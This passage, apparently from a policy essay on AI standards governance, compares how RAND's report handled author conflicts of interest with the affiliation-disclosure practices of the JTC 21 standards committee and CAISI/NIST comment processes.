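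RAND's reviewers had to consider whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors with conflicts. This is better than a general statement that some authors work in industry, because it directs reviewers to where bias could enter. The reviewers also had to disclose their own ties, and had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations might affect. However, the experts ranked specifications for red teaming second for cost-effectiveness, and reviewers could check how the authors had calculated that ranking but not whether other experts would have agreed with it. The statement doesn't discuss Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor that employs another of the authors.

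JTC 21 could adopt a similar practice without losing any of its engineers. Each expert would disclose their employer and, if they are a consultant, the clients they represent. The committee would publish this along with the origin of each major proposal. Its code of conduct currently forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. By contrast, CAISI promised in its request for information on agents to post all relevant comments without redaction. Readers can therefore compare what a security vendor asked for with the guidance that NIST eventually publishes.
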